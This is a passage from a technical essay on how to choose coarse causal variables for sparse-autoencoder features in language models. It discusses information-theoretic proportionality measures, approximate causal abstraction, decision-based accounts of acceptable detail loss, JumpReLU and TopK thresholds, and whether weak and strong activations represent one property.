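The last row is the variable "the feature is on". In the steep model, it loses more than half the information because it groups a strength at which the model hardly ever names Paris with two at which it nearly always does. A binary variable that splits the strengths in the middle loses very little, so the steep model still supports a binary description.

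In the even model neither binary variable does well, but an ordinal variable with three values ("off", "intermediate" and "full") keeps 92% of the information. That is enough if a 10% loss is acceptable, and in the steep model a binary variable is then enough too. Keeping the loss to 5% requires all four strengths in the even model and three groups in the steep one, where merging only strengths 2 and 3 keeps 97%.

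### Penalizing detail

Instead of choosing a tolerance, we could try to build a penalty for detail into the measure. Gebharter and Eronen consider dividing the mutual information by the entropy of the effect, by the entropy of the cause, or by their joint entropy, the total uncertainty about both. They propose the third as the measure of proportionality:

PROP = I(*C*; *E*) / H(*C*, *E*)

The ratio equals 1 when each value of the cause leads to exactly one value of the effect and no two lead to the same value. Needless detail in the cause lowers the ratio by increasing the denominator.

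This measure gives sensible-looking results on our two models. In the steep model, the four separate strengths score 0.34 and the binary split in the middle scores 0.55. In the even model, the four strengths score 0.22, the binary split 0.21, and the ordinal variable with three values 0.25. The binary variable therefore scores highest in the steep model and the ordinal one in the even model, without anybody having to choose a tolerance.

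But the formula is only one way to trade detail against information. In the steep model, it favours reducing the uncertainty about the strength by one bit even though this loses 0.05 bits of information about the effect. Someone who needs to predict the effect accurately may not care how many bits it takes to state the strength, and the idea of causation doesn't require them to.

Gebharter and Eronen don't think that a high score shows a cause to be more powerful or more explanatory. They measure those by dividing by the entropy of the effect, which stays the same when we regroup the cause's values. On that measure, a coarse cause can at best equal the finer one it summarizes. They conclude that if explaining an effect means saying how it would have differed had the cause been different, high-level explanations can be as good as low-level ones but never better, except for practical reasons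 such as being easier to compute or generalize. This conclusion agrees with Woodward's later view that proportionality permits coarse variables without requiring them. It also implies that any coarse-graining that loses information needs a practical reason.

### Real-valued causes

All the figures so far depend on the researcher using the four strengths equally often. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring causal specificity*, use the same tools to measure the specificity of a cause, and show that it is not well defined without a probability distribution over the cause's states. Changing the distribution can completely change the verdict on a binary variable, even when the network stays the same. In the steep model, the split in the middle keeps none of the information if the researcher uses only strengths 0 and 1, since both fall in the lower half, but all of it if she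 uses only 0 and 3.

Using each of four strengths equally often seems neutral, but there is no equivalent for a quantity that can take any real value. If every interval of length 1 had the same probability, that probability would have to be zero, and the total would be zero instead of 1. We can spread the interventions evenly over a finite range, but the answer depends on where the range ends. If the chance of "Paris" levels off near 100%, extending the range upwards adds strengths that all have nearly the same effect, and the average information falls.

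Another possibility is to weight each activation strength by how often it occurs in ordinary text, as Gebharter and Eronen do for causes in general. For a feature in a sparse autoencoder, almost all the weight then falls on zero. A variable that only distinguishes zero from nonzero may look good simply because the feature is rarely active, even if strong and weak activations have very different effects.

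Dividing by the entropy of the cause creates a further problem. Suppose that an activation lies anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, and that the chance of the effect simply equals the activation. The exact activation carries 0.279 bits about the effect. We can divide the range into equal groups and see how much each division keeps:

| Number of groups | Bits about the effect | Share kept | PROP |
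|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.189 | 68% | 0.104 |
| 4 | 0.251 | 90% | 0.091 |
| 10 | 0.273 | 98% | 0.067 |
| 1,000 | 0.279 | nearly 100% | 0.026 |

As the groups get narrower, the information approaches a limit, but the entropy of the cause grows without limit. If the effect is binary, the numerator is at most 1 bit, while the denominator is at least 10 bits with 1,024 equally likely groups and at least 20 with about a million. The score therefore falls towards zero as we write the activation to more decimal places, even though the extra digits don't change the causal relation.

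Among these four divisions, PROP ranks the one with two groups highest, even though nothing special happens at an activation of 0.5. The binary variable ranks highest only because of the penalty. The bits, by contrast, show quickly diminishing returns from extra detail, but no number of groups is a natural place to stop.

Mutual information also does not depend on the order of values or the distance between them. Swapping the labels of a weak and a strong group leaves it unchanged, so it cannot show that a variable is ordinal. Bourrat therefore discusses ordinal and quantitative variables separately in *Measuring causal invariance formally*, as cases for which information theory is not well suited.

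### Approximate abstraction

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) offers a different way to describe what a coarse variable gets wrong. It relates a detailed model of a system to an abstract model of the same system through a function that translates states of the first into states of the second. For example, the detailed model might describe wind speeds and sea temperatures at many points in the Pacific, while the abstract one describes a few patterns, such as El Niño.

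The abstract model is an exact abstraction if two procedures give the same result for every starting condition and every intervention that the modeller allows. In the first, we intervene in the detailed model, let it run, and translate the outcome. In the second, we translate the starting conditions and the intervention, then run the abstract model. Most useful scientific models fail this test. Real gases depart somewhat from the ideal gas law, and the El Niño model predicts sea temperatures only roughly. Beckers and colleagues therefore extend the account to abstract models that only approximate the detailed one. The survey *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024) lists this extension among the foundations of research that uses simpler causal models to explain neural networks.

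A simple way to apply the idea to our feature is to measure the coarse model's largest prediction error. Suppose that, for the steep model, it predicts a 5% chance of "Paris" at strengths 0 and 1, and a 95% chance at strengths 2 and 3. It is then off by 5 percentage points at every strength. For the even model, the best predictions with the same split are 1/6 and 5/6, which are off by about 17 points. "On" does worse in both models, because a single prediction for strengths 1, 2 and 3 must be off by at least 33 points at one or more of them in the even model, and by at least 45 in the steep one.

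Unlike mutual information, this worst error does not depend on how often each strength occurs, and it also works for real numbers. In the example where the chance equals the activation, the worst error is 25 percentage points with two equal groups and 5 with ten. A researcher who wants to be within 5 points therefore needs at least ten groups, whatever the distribution of activations. The drawback is that a strength that occurs once in a million sentences counts as much as one that occurs once in ten. She could use the average error instead, but then she would need a distribution.

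Which interventions count is also up to the modeller. Beckers and colleagues include a set of allowed interventions in the definition of a causal model, partly because some changes make no sense at the abstract level. It is unclear, for instance, what it would mean to change the temperature of an ideal gas while keeping its pressure and volume constant. For a feature, one might exclude strengths far above any that the network produces by itself. A coarse variable may be accurate within the usual range and badly wrong when a researcher pushes the feature to ten times its normal maximum. (In their formal treatment, Beckers and colleagues assume for simplicity that every variable has finitely many values, so a continuous activation would first need rounding.)

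### Who decides how much loss is acceptable?

David Kinney and Tania Lombrozo think that how much detail may be dropped depends on what people want to do. In their post on The Brains Blog, they imagine that smoking 20 Marlboros a day carries a slightly higher risk of lung cancer than smoking 20 cigarettes of another brand. A variable that distinguishes the brands then gives more information about cancer than one that only separates smokers from non-smokers. But someone who wants to avoid cancer, and would quit smoking whatever the brand, can reasonably think in terms of smokers and non-smokers. If they could find out whether someone smokes, they would pay nothing extra to learn the brand as well.

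They later developed this into a theory and tested it. Kinney and Lombrozo (2024), in *Building compressed causal models of the world*, define the value of a variable *C* to a person who has to choose an action as

V(*C*) = Σ꜀ P(*c*) maxₐ E[*u* | *a*, *c*] − maxₐ E[*u* | *a*]

The first term is the utility *u* she can expect if she learns the value of *C* before choosing her action *a*, and the second is the utility she can expect if she chooses without knowing it. Replacing a fine variable with a coarse one lowers her expected utility by the difference between their values. If that difference is zero, the lost detail would not have raised her expected utility, however many bits it contained.

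Suppose the even model's feature affects whether the model reveals a password, with chances of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 at the four strengths. An operator can see the strength and block the response. If a leak is twice as bad for her as blocking, she should block whenever the chance of a leak is above 1/2, so she only needs to know whether the strength is in the upper half. If a leak is five times as bad, she should block whenever the chance is above 1/5, so she only needs to know whether the feature is on.

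Each binary variable is perfect for one of these situations, even though the first loses 35% of the information about the effect and the second loses 42%. If the two were swapped, an operator who faces a cost of 5 would know only which half the strength is in. She would let strengths 0 and 1 through, and her average cost per response would rise from 0.75 to about 0.92.

Kinney and Lombrozo show that losing bits of information is a special case of losing utility. It is the utility lost by someone whose only aim is to predict the effect's probabilities and who is rewarded on a logarithmic scale for getting them right. So a researcher who reports that a binary variable keeps 93% of the information has already adopted that goal, though it is a very general one.

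In their first experiment, 450 people each read about a fictional mushroom, insect or rock. In the insect version, 70% of the larvae in a warm, dry tank developed blue wings, compared with only 1% in a cold tank. In a warm, humid tank, 70%, 85% or 98% did, depending on the participant. Participants then rated how good it would be to include various claims in a summary, including "raising the larvae in a warm tank causes blue wings" and a version that specified a warm, humid tank. Leaving out the humidity loses no information when the humid-tank figure is 70%, 0.01 bits when it is 85% and 0.06 bits when it is 98%.

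When the coarser claim lost no information, participants on average rated it higher than the more detailed one. With a loss of 0.01 bits, the ratings did not differ significantly, and with a loss of 0.06 bits, participants preferred the more detailed claim. The share who strictly preferred the coarser claim fell from 36% to 21% and then to 10%. Its average rating still stayed positive, so people did not treat it as unacceptable.

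A later experiment divided temperature into four bands, which is closer to a graded activation. Participants preferred a claim that merged the two middle bands when both had a 70% success rate, but preferred the more detailed claim when the rates were 70% and 98%. Kinney and Lombrozo report that the results of all six studies, with 2,364 participants, fit their theory, including its prediction that people mind losing detail less when it doesn't bear on their decision.

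These results show a tendency, but they don't establish exactly how much detail people will give up. In the first experiment, the statistical model based on information loss explained only about 8% of the variation in how much people preferred one claim to the other. In the fourth, which introduced decisions, the researchers excluded 408 people for failing comprehension checks and kept 372, although they found similar patterns when they included everyone. The experiments also concern general claims, and Kinney and Lombrozo mention earlier work in which people preferred concrete explanations of single events even when the details didn't help predict the effect. So people might accept "this feature makes the model name Paris" as a general claim and still want the feature's exact strength when they ask about one sentence.

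Woodward had resisted this approach in his book. He agrees that proportionality is pragmatic in that it serves the purpose of manipulating and controlling effects, but denies that it depends on individuals' peculiar interests. Kinney and Lombrozo doubt that this purpose can be sharply separated from such interests, since even "smoking causes lung cancer" is valuable mainly because people happen to want to avoid cancer.

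In his comment on the post, Woodward replies that many standard examples involve no real trade-off. For instance, a description of a dilute gas that leaves out its molecules fails so rarely that physicists can ignore the exceptions whatever their goals. He sees this as compression "pretty much without loss". Citing red instead of scarlet to explain Sophie's pecking is equally harmless.

He accepts that other cases involve trade-offs, and distinguishes two kinds. In the first, people give up information about an effect to gain something inquirers generally value, such as a claim that holds in more situations. "Smoking causes lung cancer" applies far more widely than a precise probability for people who smoke 20 Marlboros a day. In the second, they give up information because it takes resources to collect, remember, use or communicate. He finds the proposal to model such trade-offs "mostly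 plausible", but wonders what it would explain if everyone makes them differently, and doubts that there is a single correct standard for how people should make them.

For networks, the first kind of trade-off gives the better reason to drop detail. The exact curve relating a feature's strength to the chance of "Paris" may differ from sentence to sentence, while the coarser claim that strong activations usually produce "Paris" holds for most sentences. A researcher can defend the coarser claim without mentioning her own interests, but she has to show that it holds across sentences.

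Kinney and Lombrozo's account seems right when someone has a particular decision to make. The two operators disagree about which binary variable to use, but they agree on all the facts about the network, including how likely a leak is at each strength. Which of those facts each operator needs depends on that operator's costs. Woodward's worry has more force when a researcher publishes an explanation for readers whose costs she doesn't know. She can then report the whole curve and let readers choose their own cutoffs.

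### When noise favours a few values

Noise itself seems to favour discrete variables in one way. So far we have taken the frequencies of the strengths as given. Suppose instead that we choose them so that the effect carries as much information as possible about the strength we set.

In the even model, the strength and the effect share the most information, 1 bit, when we set the strength to 0 half the time and to 3 the other half. They share 0.541 bits when we use all four strengths equally often. The same choice is best in the steep model, where it raises the shared information from 0.766 bits to 1. The intermediate strengths only add uncertainty, because we can replace any of them with a mixture of 0 and 3 that produces the effect just as often overall, and the outcome is then certain once we know which strength was used. By the same reasoning, two values are always enough to maximize the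 shared information when the effect is binary, even if the cause can take any real value and the chance of the effect rises smoothly.

In 1971 the engineer Joel Smith proved a more surprising result for effects that are real numbers. He considered a signal that has to stay within a fixed range and reaches the receiver with random noise added that follows a bell curve. The best way to send information is to use only finitely many values, separated by gaps, even though the whole range is available. If the range is narrow compared with the noise, two values are best, one at each end. More values become useful as the noise gets weaker.

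Henry Mattingly and colleagues applied similar mathematics to scientific models in 2018. They asked which distribution over a model's parameters would let an experiment convey the most information about them. When data are limited, the best distribution again concentrates on separate points, many of them at the edges of the allowed parameter range, where the model becomes simpler. For a single toss of a coin of unknown bias, for instance, the best distribution contains only coins that always land heads and coins that always land tails.

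In *Causal Geometry* (2020), Pavel Chvykov and Erik Hoel argue that a coarse causal model can be more informative than a detailed one if it better matches the interventions that people can actually carry out. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the comparison changes the distribution of interventions along with the variable. Suppose the chances of the effect at four strengths are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Using each strength equally often gives 0.811 bits. If we merge the first three and use the two resulting values equally often, we get 1 bit. The gain comes from using the highest strength half the time instead of a quarter of the time, which we could have done without merging. With the original frequencies, the merged variable still carries 0.811 bits.

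These results need assumptions that often fail for features. Smith's theorem requires the signal to have a limited range. If only the signal's average power is limited, the best distribution is continuous. All of the results assume that someone chooses the distribution to maximize information, whereas a language model's activations on ordinary text follow whatever distribution its training and the text produce. The results also assume noise, but a network's computation up to the logits is normally deterministic, so any randomness comes from sampling the next token or from differences between sentences that the researcher's description omits.

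The results also identify which values to use, but not which ones to treat as the same. An experiment that uses only strengths 0 and 3 makes the effect as informative as possible, but it would turn out the same way whether the chances at strengths 1 and 2 were 0.1 and 0.9 or 1/3 and 2/3.

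## What does the threshold in a JumpReLU autoencoder decide?

Training sets each feature's threshold in a JumpReLU autoencoder by balancing the error in reconstructing one layer against the number of features used. Neither quantity depends on what later layers do with the reconstruction, so the threshold need not mark the feature strength at which the language model's output changes. Researchers therefore can't rely on the threshold in place of interventions to identify the proportional cause.

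### From activations to features and back

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, proposed this design for language models, using an activation function that other researchers had already named JumpReLU in 2019. The autoencoder processes a layer's activations **x** in three steps:

1. For each feature, the encoder computes a weighted sum of the activations and adds a constant. The result, *z*, is the feature's pre-activation.
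2. If *z* is greater than the feature's threshold θ, the feature's activation *f* equals *z*. Otherwise *f* is 0.
3. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction **d** by its *f*, and adds up the results and a constant to get a reconstruction **x̂**.

With a threshold of 2, pre-activations of 1.9, 2.1 and 7 become 0, 2.1 and 7. Training tries to minimize the average of

loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ × (number of active features)

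The first term of the training loss is the squared reconstruction error, summed over the layer's units. The second adds a fixed penalty, λ, for each active feature, however strong it is. The researcher chooses λ, and training adjusts the thresholds.

### Two faults of ReLU

Earlier autoencoders used ReLU, which in effect fixes every threshold at zero. Suppose the pre-activation of a feature for French text is about 5 on French sentences and between −1 and 1 on English ones, because other features point in partly similar directions. ReLU removes the negative values but keeps the small positive ones, so the feature often produces false positives on English text. Lowering the encoder's constant by 1 would remove them, but it would also reduce the value on French sentences to about 4. A JumpReLU threshold of 1 removes the false positives without changing the values on French sentences.

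This underestimation is called shrinkage, and the usual penalty for ReLU autoencoders makes it worse. Because the number of active features gives no useful gradient, researchers penalized the sum of the features' strengths instead. For a single feature with a true strength of *z*, the loss for an estimate *f* is (*z* − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is smallest when *f* is *z* − λ/2. With λ at 1, true strengths of 5 and 2.5 become 4.5 and 2. Their order and the difference between them stay the same, but their ratio rises from 2 to 2.25.

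Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the reconstructions of ReLU autoencoders were systematically too small, and more so as the penalty increased. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the same features active and looked for the strengths that would reconstruct the layer best. For ReLU autoencoders, these strengths were on average higher than the encoder's.

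### Training a threshold that has no gradient

Training normally adjusts each parameter according to how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. This fails for a JumpReLU threshold θ, because raising θ from 2 to 2.001 has no effect on an input unless its pre-activation lies between those values, in which case the feature's output drops abruptly to zero. The gradient with respect to θ is therefore zero for almost every input.

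The average loss over all inputs does change smoothly, because a rising threshold turns the feature off for more and more of them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that its slope is

(*R* − λ) × *p*(θ)

Here *R* is the average increase in reconstruction error from turning the feature off when its pre-activation is exactly at the threshold, and *p*(θ) measures how common such pre-activations are. Raising the threshold reduces the loss if *R* is less than the penalty λ and increases it if *R* is greater.

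Training uses a straight-through estimator to estimate this slope from a batch of inputs. The autoencoder computes its outputs with the real jump, but when it computes gradients, it replaces the jump's derivative with an artificial one that is nonzero only in a narrow window around θ. As a result, only inputs that barely turn the feature on, or barely fail to, affect the threshold. If the window is too narrow, too few inputs fall inside it and the estimate is noisy, but widening it too much biases the estimate by including inputs that are not close to the threshold.

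In this version, the penalty acts only on the thresholds. The weights of the encoder and decoder receive gradients only from the reconstruction error.

### Results in 2024 and current use

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU with two other designs, Gated and TopK, on three layers of Google's language model Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries of about 131,000 features. They replaced a layer's activations with the reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. For a given average number of active features, JumpReLU outperformed Gated and matched or slightly outperformed TopK. Five people rated 405 features and found the three designs about equally interpretable.

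This comparison takes later layers into account because it measures the model's predictions, but it tests the whole reconstruction at once. A dictionary could therefore preserve the predictions well even if most of its thresholds were far from any activation strength at which the output changes.

JumpReLU is still widely used. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released JumpReLU autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses them. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) and *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) use the older Gemma 2 autoencoders with their released thresholds. Not everyone has adopted JumpReLU, though. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*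 (2026) covers both JumpReLU and TopK versions of transcoders, which are related to autoencoders but predict the output of part of a network from its input.

### Why the simplest threshold is the square root of λ

Suppose that all the features in a dictionary have directions of length 1 at right angles to one another, and that each pre-activation measures exactly how much of its feature the layer contains. Then we can consider each feature separately. If the autoencoder keeps a feature with pre-activation *z*, it reconstructs that part of the layer perfectly and pays λ. If it drops the feature, it pays nothing for it but adds *z*² to the squared error. It should therefore keep the feature when

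*z*² > λ, that is, when *z* > √λ

So the best threshold is √λ for every feature. The slope formula gives the same result, because *R* is θ² in this case and the slope is zero when θ² equals λ.

We can compare this with the boundary of 1.5 between "London" and "Paris" in the Eiffel Tower example, where *L* = 2*a* − 3. Suppose *a* is the feature's pre-activation and different researchers train autoencoders on the same layer with different penalties.

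| λ | Threshold | Where "on" and "Paris" disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | From 1 to 1.5, the feature is on but the output is "London" |
| 2.25 | 1.5 | Nowhere |
| 4 | 2 | From 1.5 to 2, the feature is off but the output is "Paris" |
| 9 | 3 | From 1.5 to 3, the feature is off but the output is "Paris" |

The language model is the same in every row. "On" is the proportional cause of "Paris" only if a researcher sets λ to 2.25, and reconstructing the layer gives her no reason to choose that value.

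We can also keep the autoencoder fixed and change the language model. Suppose later layers respond twice as strongly to the feature, so that *L* = 4*a* − 3. The output now changes at *a* = 0.75 instead of 1.5, but the layer's activations are the same, so training would produce the same threshold, √λ. This is a reconstruction threshold, above which including the feature reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the sparsity penalty. The activation at which the output changes is a causal threshold, and it depends on how later layers respond to the feature.

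### Dictionaries with overlapping features

In real dictionaries, the directions are not all at right angles, so the features' contributions to the reconstruction can overlap. Suppose that when a feature is at its threshold, the other active features already supply a quarter of what it would contribute. Keeping it then makes the reconstruction overshoot slightly, so it reduces the squared error by only θ²/2, and the best threshold rises from √λ to √(2λ), or about 41%. If the others supply half, the overshoot cancels the whole benefit, and the feature isn't worth keeping for any positive λ.

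The slope formula averages over all the inputs that put a feature at its threshold. Besides λ, each feature's threshold therefore depends on which other features tend to be active at the same time, and so depends on the training text and the rest of the dictionary. This makes the simple formula less accurate, but it doesn't bring the threshold closer to the causal one, because the calculation still involves only one layer.

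A result in *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) seems to make thresholds less arbitrary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained JumpReLU autoencoders on them with a method from Anthropic. Over a wide range of penalties, the autoencoders ended up with about 11 active features without being given that number.

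The method that Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) describe in a set of preliminary notes in *Circuits Updates* differs from the original in two main ways. It lets the artificial gradient reach all the autoencoder's parameters, and it replaces the fixed penalty with one that rises smoothly from zero as a feature's activation grows. The new penalty soon levels off, so it is still nearly constant for all but very weak features.

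The structure of the artificial data probably explains much of the result. Each feature was either absent or present with a strength that varied around an average. If absent features have a pre-activation of 0 and present ones are always between 4 and 6, any threshold from 0 to 4 turns the same features on, so the simple formula gives the same classification for every λ up to 16. If the strengths were spread evenly from 0 to 6, raising λ from 1 to 4 would move the threshold from 1 to 2 and turn off another sixth of the cases.

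An autoencoder can find a real division between "absent" and "present" if the activations themselves contain a gap, and the division would then reflect the layer and not just the researcher's penalty. That division would still not be a causal threshold, because "Paris" might require a strength of 5, and then "present" would include lower strengths that lead to "London".

Nobody knows the true number of active features in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B were best for classifying text with only a few features when about 200 were active per token, whereas many public dictionaries have fewer than 100. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the "canonical" versions of the Gemma 2 dictionaries, which have about 100. Google's download page for some of the newer dictionaries,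 *gemma scope 2 4b it*, offers versions with targets of 10–20, 30–60 and 60–150 active features, and Google recommends the middle one for most tasks. The number of active features for a given token can therefore differ tenfold depending on which file a researcher downloads.

That doesn't necessarily affect every conclusion. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* uses dictionaries with 10–20 active features, but its main result held when the experiments varied that number. A claim that a particular feature was off when the model produced a particular word is more likely to be affected.

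Changing the penalty can also change what a feature stands for. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso allowed only 5 active features on data that needed 11, the autoencoder learned directions that mixed several true features together. Its squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features that was also limited to 5 active features. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee the right directions, let alone the right thresholds. The rows of the table above are also an idealization, since a much higher λ might produce a different feature instead of the same feature with a higher threshold.

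### Zero, or a number above the threshold

The output of a JumpReLU feature can be 0 or any number above the threshold θ, but nothing in between, so it is not simply continuous. It is not binary either, because strengths of 3 and 7 remain different, though some autoencoders do make every feature strictly on or off. Spending on cars is similar, because most households spend nothing in a given month and the others spend thousands.

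A JumpReLU activation resembles the hybrid variable that proportionality supports for a ReLU-shaped dependence, but this would justify the hybrid only if the effect were flat below θ. In the language model itself, later layers still receive a pre-activation of 1.8 when the threshold is 2. In the original Eiffel Tower example, that value makes *L* 0.6 and the output "Paris".

If a researcher replaces the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, later layers receive 0 instead of 1.8, *L* falls to −3, and the model outputs "London". With a threshold of 2, whether the feature is on perfectly predicts the altered model's token, because any strength above 2 leads to "Paris" and 0 leads to "London". So "the feature was on" can be the proportional cause in the altered model but the wrong cause in the original. Adding the reconstruction error back in restores the 1.8 and the original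 behaviour.

The Gated design computes the two parts of the output separately, a gate that is 1 or 0 and a magnitude, and multiplies them. During training, the sparsity penalty applies only to the calculation that determines the gate, so it does not directly shrink the magnitudes. In tests on models with up to 7 billion parameters, Gated autoencoders needed about half as many active features as ReLU ones for similar reconstructions.

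Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues recommend a version of the gated autoencoder in which the gate and the magnitude use the same direction in the layer and differ only in scale and an added constant. They show that this version is equivalent to JumpReLU, with the gate opening when the pre-activation passes a threshold. The gate and the magnitude therefore fail Woodward's test for distinct variables, since a closed gate can't occur with a pre-activation far above the threshold. They are two descriptions of one quantity rather than separate binary and continuous causes. If they used different directions, they could vary separately, and it would make sense to ask which of them caused an effect.

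### When being on depends on the other features

For each token, TopK keeps the *k* largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero, without a threshold for individual features. The researcher therefore chooses *k* instead of λ. Gao and colleagues list several advantages, including that TopK avoids shrinkage, but think that using exactly *k* features for every token is probably not ideal.

Suppose a TopK autoencoder has three features and *k* is 2. A feature with a pre-activation of 3 is on if the other two are at 1 and 2, but off if they are at 5 and 6. A researcher could therefore turn it off by raising the other two above 3, without changing its own pre-activation. This wouldn't work under JumpReLU, where a feature is on whenever its own pre-activation exceeds its threshold.

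This makes "on" a poor description of which of the feature's values cause the output. In the Eiffel Tower example, a pre-activation of 2.7 leads to "Paris" even if stronger features unrelated to Paris or London push the feature out of the top *k*. The feature would then be off in the autoencoder, although ablating it in the language model would change the output. A ranking could be the proportional cause if a later layer compared the features with one another, but the autoencoder's ranking is not evidence that any layer does.

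A variant called BatchTopK selects the largest pre-activations across a batch of tokens during training. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso explain, its users then convert it into a JumpReLU autoencoder with one threshold for all features. Whether a feature is "on" then depends once again only on its own pre-activation. The √λ formula predicts one shared threshold for features at right angles, but a shared threshold may fit real features badly. In a Gemma 2 2B dictionary with 750 active features, some features seemed to be on too often and others too rarely.

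### Tying the threshold to the output

An autoencoder's training can take account of what later layers do. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) replaced a layer of GPT-2 small with the autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model. Their loss penalized the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new token probabilities and the original ones, and no longer included the error in reconstructing the layer. KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are the same.

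For a similar loss in predictive accuracy, an ordinary autoencoder needed about 69 active features per token and the new kind needed about 28. Many of the extra features apparently helped describe the layer but not predict tokens. The new kind took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

The reconstruction might produce the right output probabilities through computations in the later layers that the original model doesn't use, and the activations in those layers did differ considerably from the originals. When Braun and colleagues added a penalty for these differences, the later activations became much more similar to the originals, and the autoencoder still needed only about 37 features.

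Their autoencoders used ReLU and a penalty on total strength, so they had no learned thresholds. We can still work out how training on the output would set a JumpReLU threshold in the Eiffel Tower example. Suppose the loss increases by λ when the feature is on, and by the resulting KL divergence when the feature is dropped. When *a* is 1, dropping the feature changes the probability of "Paris" from 27% to 5%, a divergence of about 0.17 (using natural logarithms). The divergence is about 0.50 when *a* is 1.5 and about 1.08 when *a* is 2. The threshold is where the two penalties are equal, so setting λ to these three divergences would give thresholds of 1, 1.5 and 2.

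When the autoencoder is trained on the output, the threshold depends on the later layers. If they responded twice as strongly to the feature, a λ of 0.50 would give a threshold of 0.75 instead of 1.5, whereas the reconstruction threshold would stay the same. The choice of λ still matters because the probabilities change smoothly, with no natural point at which the feature begins to count. The threshold is therefore a limit on how much effect we are willing to ignore, much like the tolerances for lossy coarse-graining. Only one value of λ would put it at the boundary between "Paris" and "London".

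Researchers can also measure the effects of individual features. Gao and colleagues set features to zero one at a time and recorded how widely the resulting changes spread across the logits. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used each active feature's strength and the model's gradients to estimate its effect on the logit of the correct next token. Their idea came from a proposal by Chris Olah and others to train autoencoders so that few features have large effects. Both measures can show that an active feature has little effect, but neither finds the strength at which the output would change. The first compares a feature's actual strength only with zero, and the second assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the strength.

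A single threshold per feature may also be too simple, however it is trained. When a second feature that favours "Paris" had an activation of 1, the causal threshold for the first fell from 1.5 to 1. In a real model, many other features shift the causal threshold from one sentence to the next, but the JumpReLU threshold is the same for every sentence. A researcher looking for the causal threshold in a particular sentence should therefore also test strengths below the autoencoder's threshold.

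## Are weak and strong activations degrees of one property?

When we test a feature at many strengths, we treat them all as degrees of one property. Yablo's requirement rests on a similar assumption, because it compares a determinable with its determinates, such as red with scarlet. Suppose an activation of 5 on some feature stands for Arabic script, while an activation of 0.2 stands for something unrelated. "The feature was active" would then be more like "the target was red or the trainer was whistling" than "the target was red".

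### What the relation requires

A property can be more specific than another without being a determinate of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* gives an example from John Searle: "yellow" is more specific than "yellow or angry", but being yellow isn't a way of being yellow-or-angry in the sense that it is a way of being coloured. Determinates of the same determinable also resemble one another with respect to it, and we can usually compare how closely. When W. E. Johnson introduced the terms "determinable" and "determinate" in 1921, he noted that red differs more from yellow than from orange.

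Eric Funkhouser proposed a more precise account in 2006. To find a determinable's dimensions, we ask how things that have it can differ in that very respect. Colours, for example, can differ in hue, saturation and brightness. These dimensions are the axes of a space in which an exact shade is a point and red is a region. One property is then a determinate of another if it meets three conditions:

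- it varies along the same dimensions
- it has every feature that the other property requires without variation, as all triangles must have three sides
- its region is a proper part of the other's region

"Active" easily passes this test as a description of a number. Its only dimension is strength, its region is everything above zero, and 0.2 and 5 are points in that region. But the positions of any dial would also pass. Researchers usually want to explain a model's output by what the number represents, so they need a determinable such as "representing Arabic script". The values 0.2 and 5 are determinates of that only if both represent Arabic script and differ in how they do so, which only experiments can establish.

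### What weak activations respond to

The Arabic example comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), an early paper on sparse autoencoders. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained one on a one-layer language model and examined a feature that responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That 81% share varied with the strength of the activation, from 25% when the feature was barely active to 98% when its activation was above 5.

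Three quarters of the weakest activations occurred on something other than Arabic. The weakest activations were still informative, since the 25% that occurred on Arabic is about 190 times Arabic's share of the training text. Some of the errors may also be specific to one dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained a second language model from a different random starting point and found a matching feature, whose activations correlated at 0.91 with those of the first. The second feature was more specific to Arabic at strengths between 0 and 1.

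They also set the feature to zero in two groups of texts, one with activations about half as strong as the other, and measured how the model's predictions changed. In both groups, the feature had helped the model predict Arabic characters, and its effect was larger where it was stronger. We would expect this if the strengths were degrees of one property. But half of a strong activation is not necessarily weak, so the result doesn't settle what happens at 0.2.

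Eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found a similar pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model of the time. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 activating texts for each of four features matched the feature's description. Strong activations matched very well and weak ones less well. The strongest activations of a Golden Gate Bridge feature were nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included similar bridges, other monuments and related tourist attractions. Weak activations of a feature for transit infrastructure even included assembly instructions about which holes to put parts through. (Templeton and colleagues chose the four features because they were easy to interpret, so typical features may be less tidy.)

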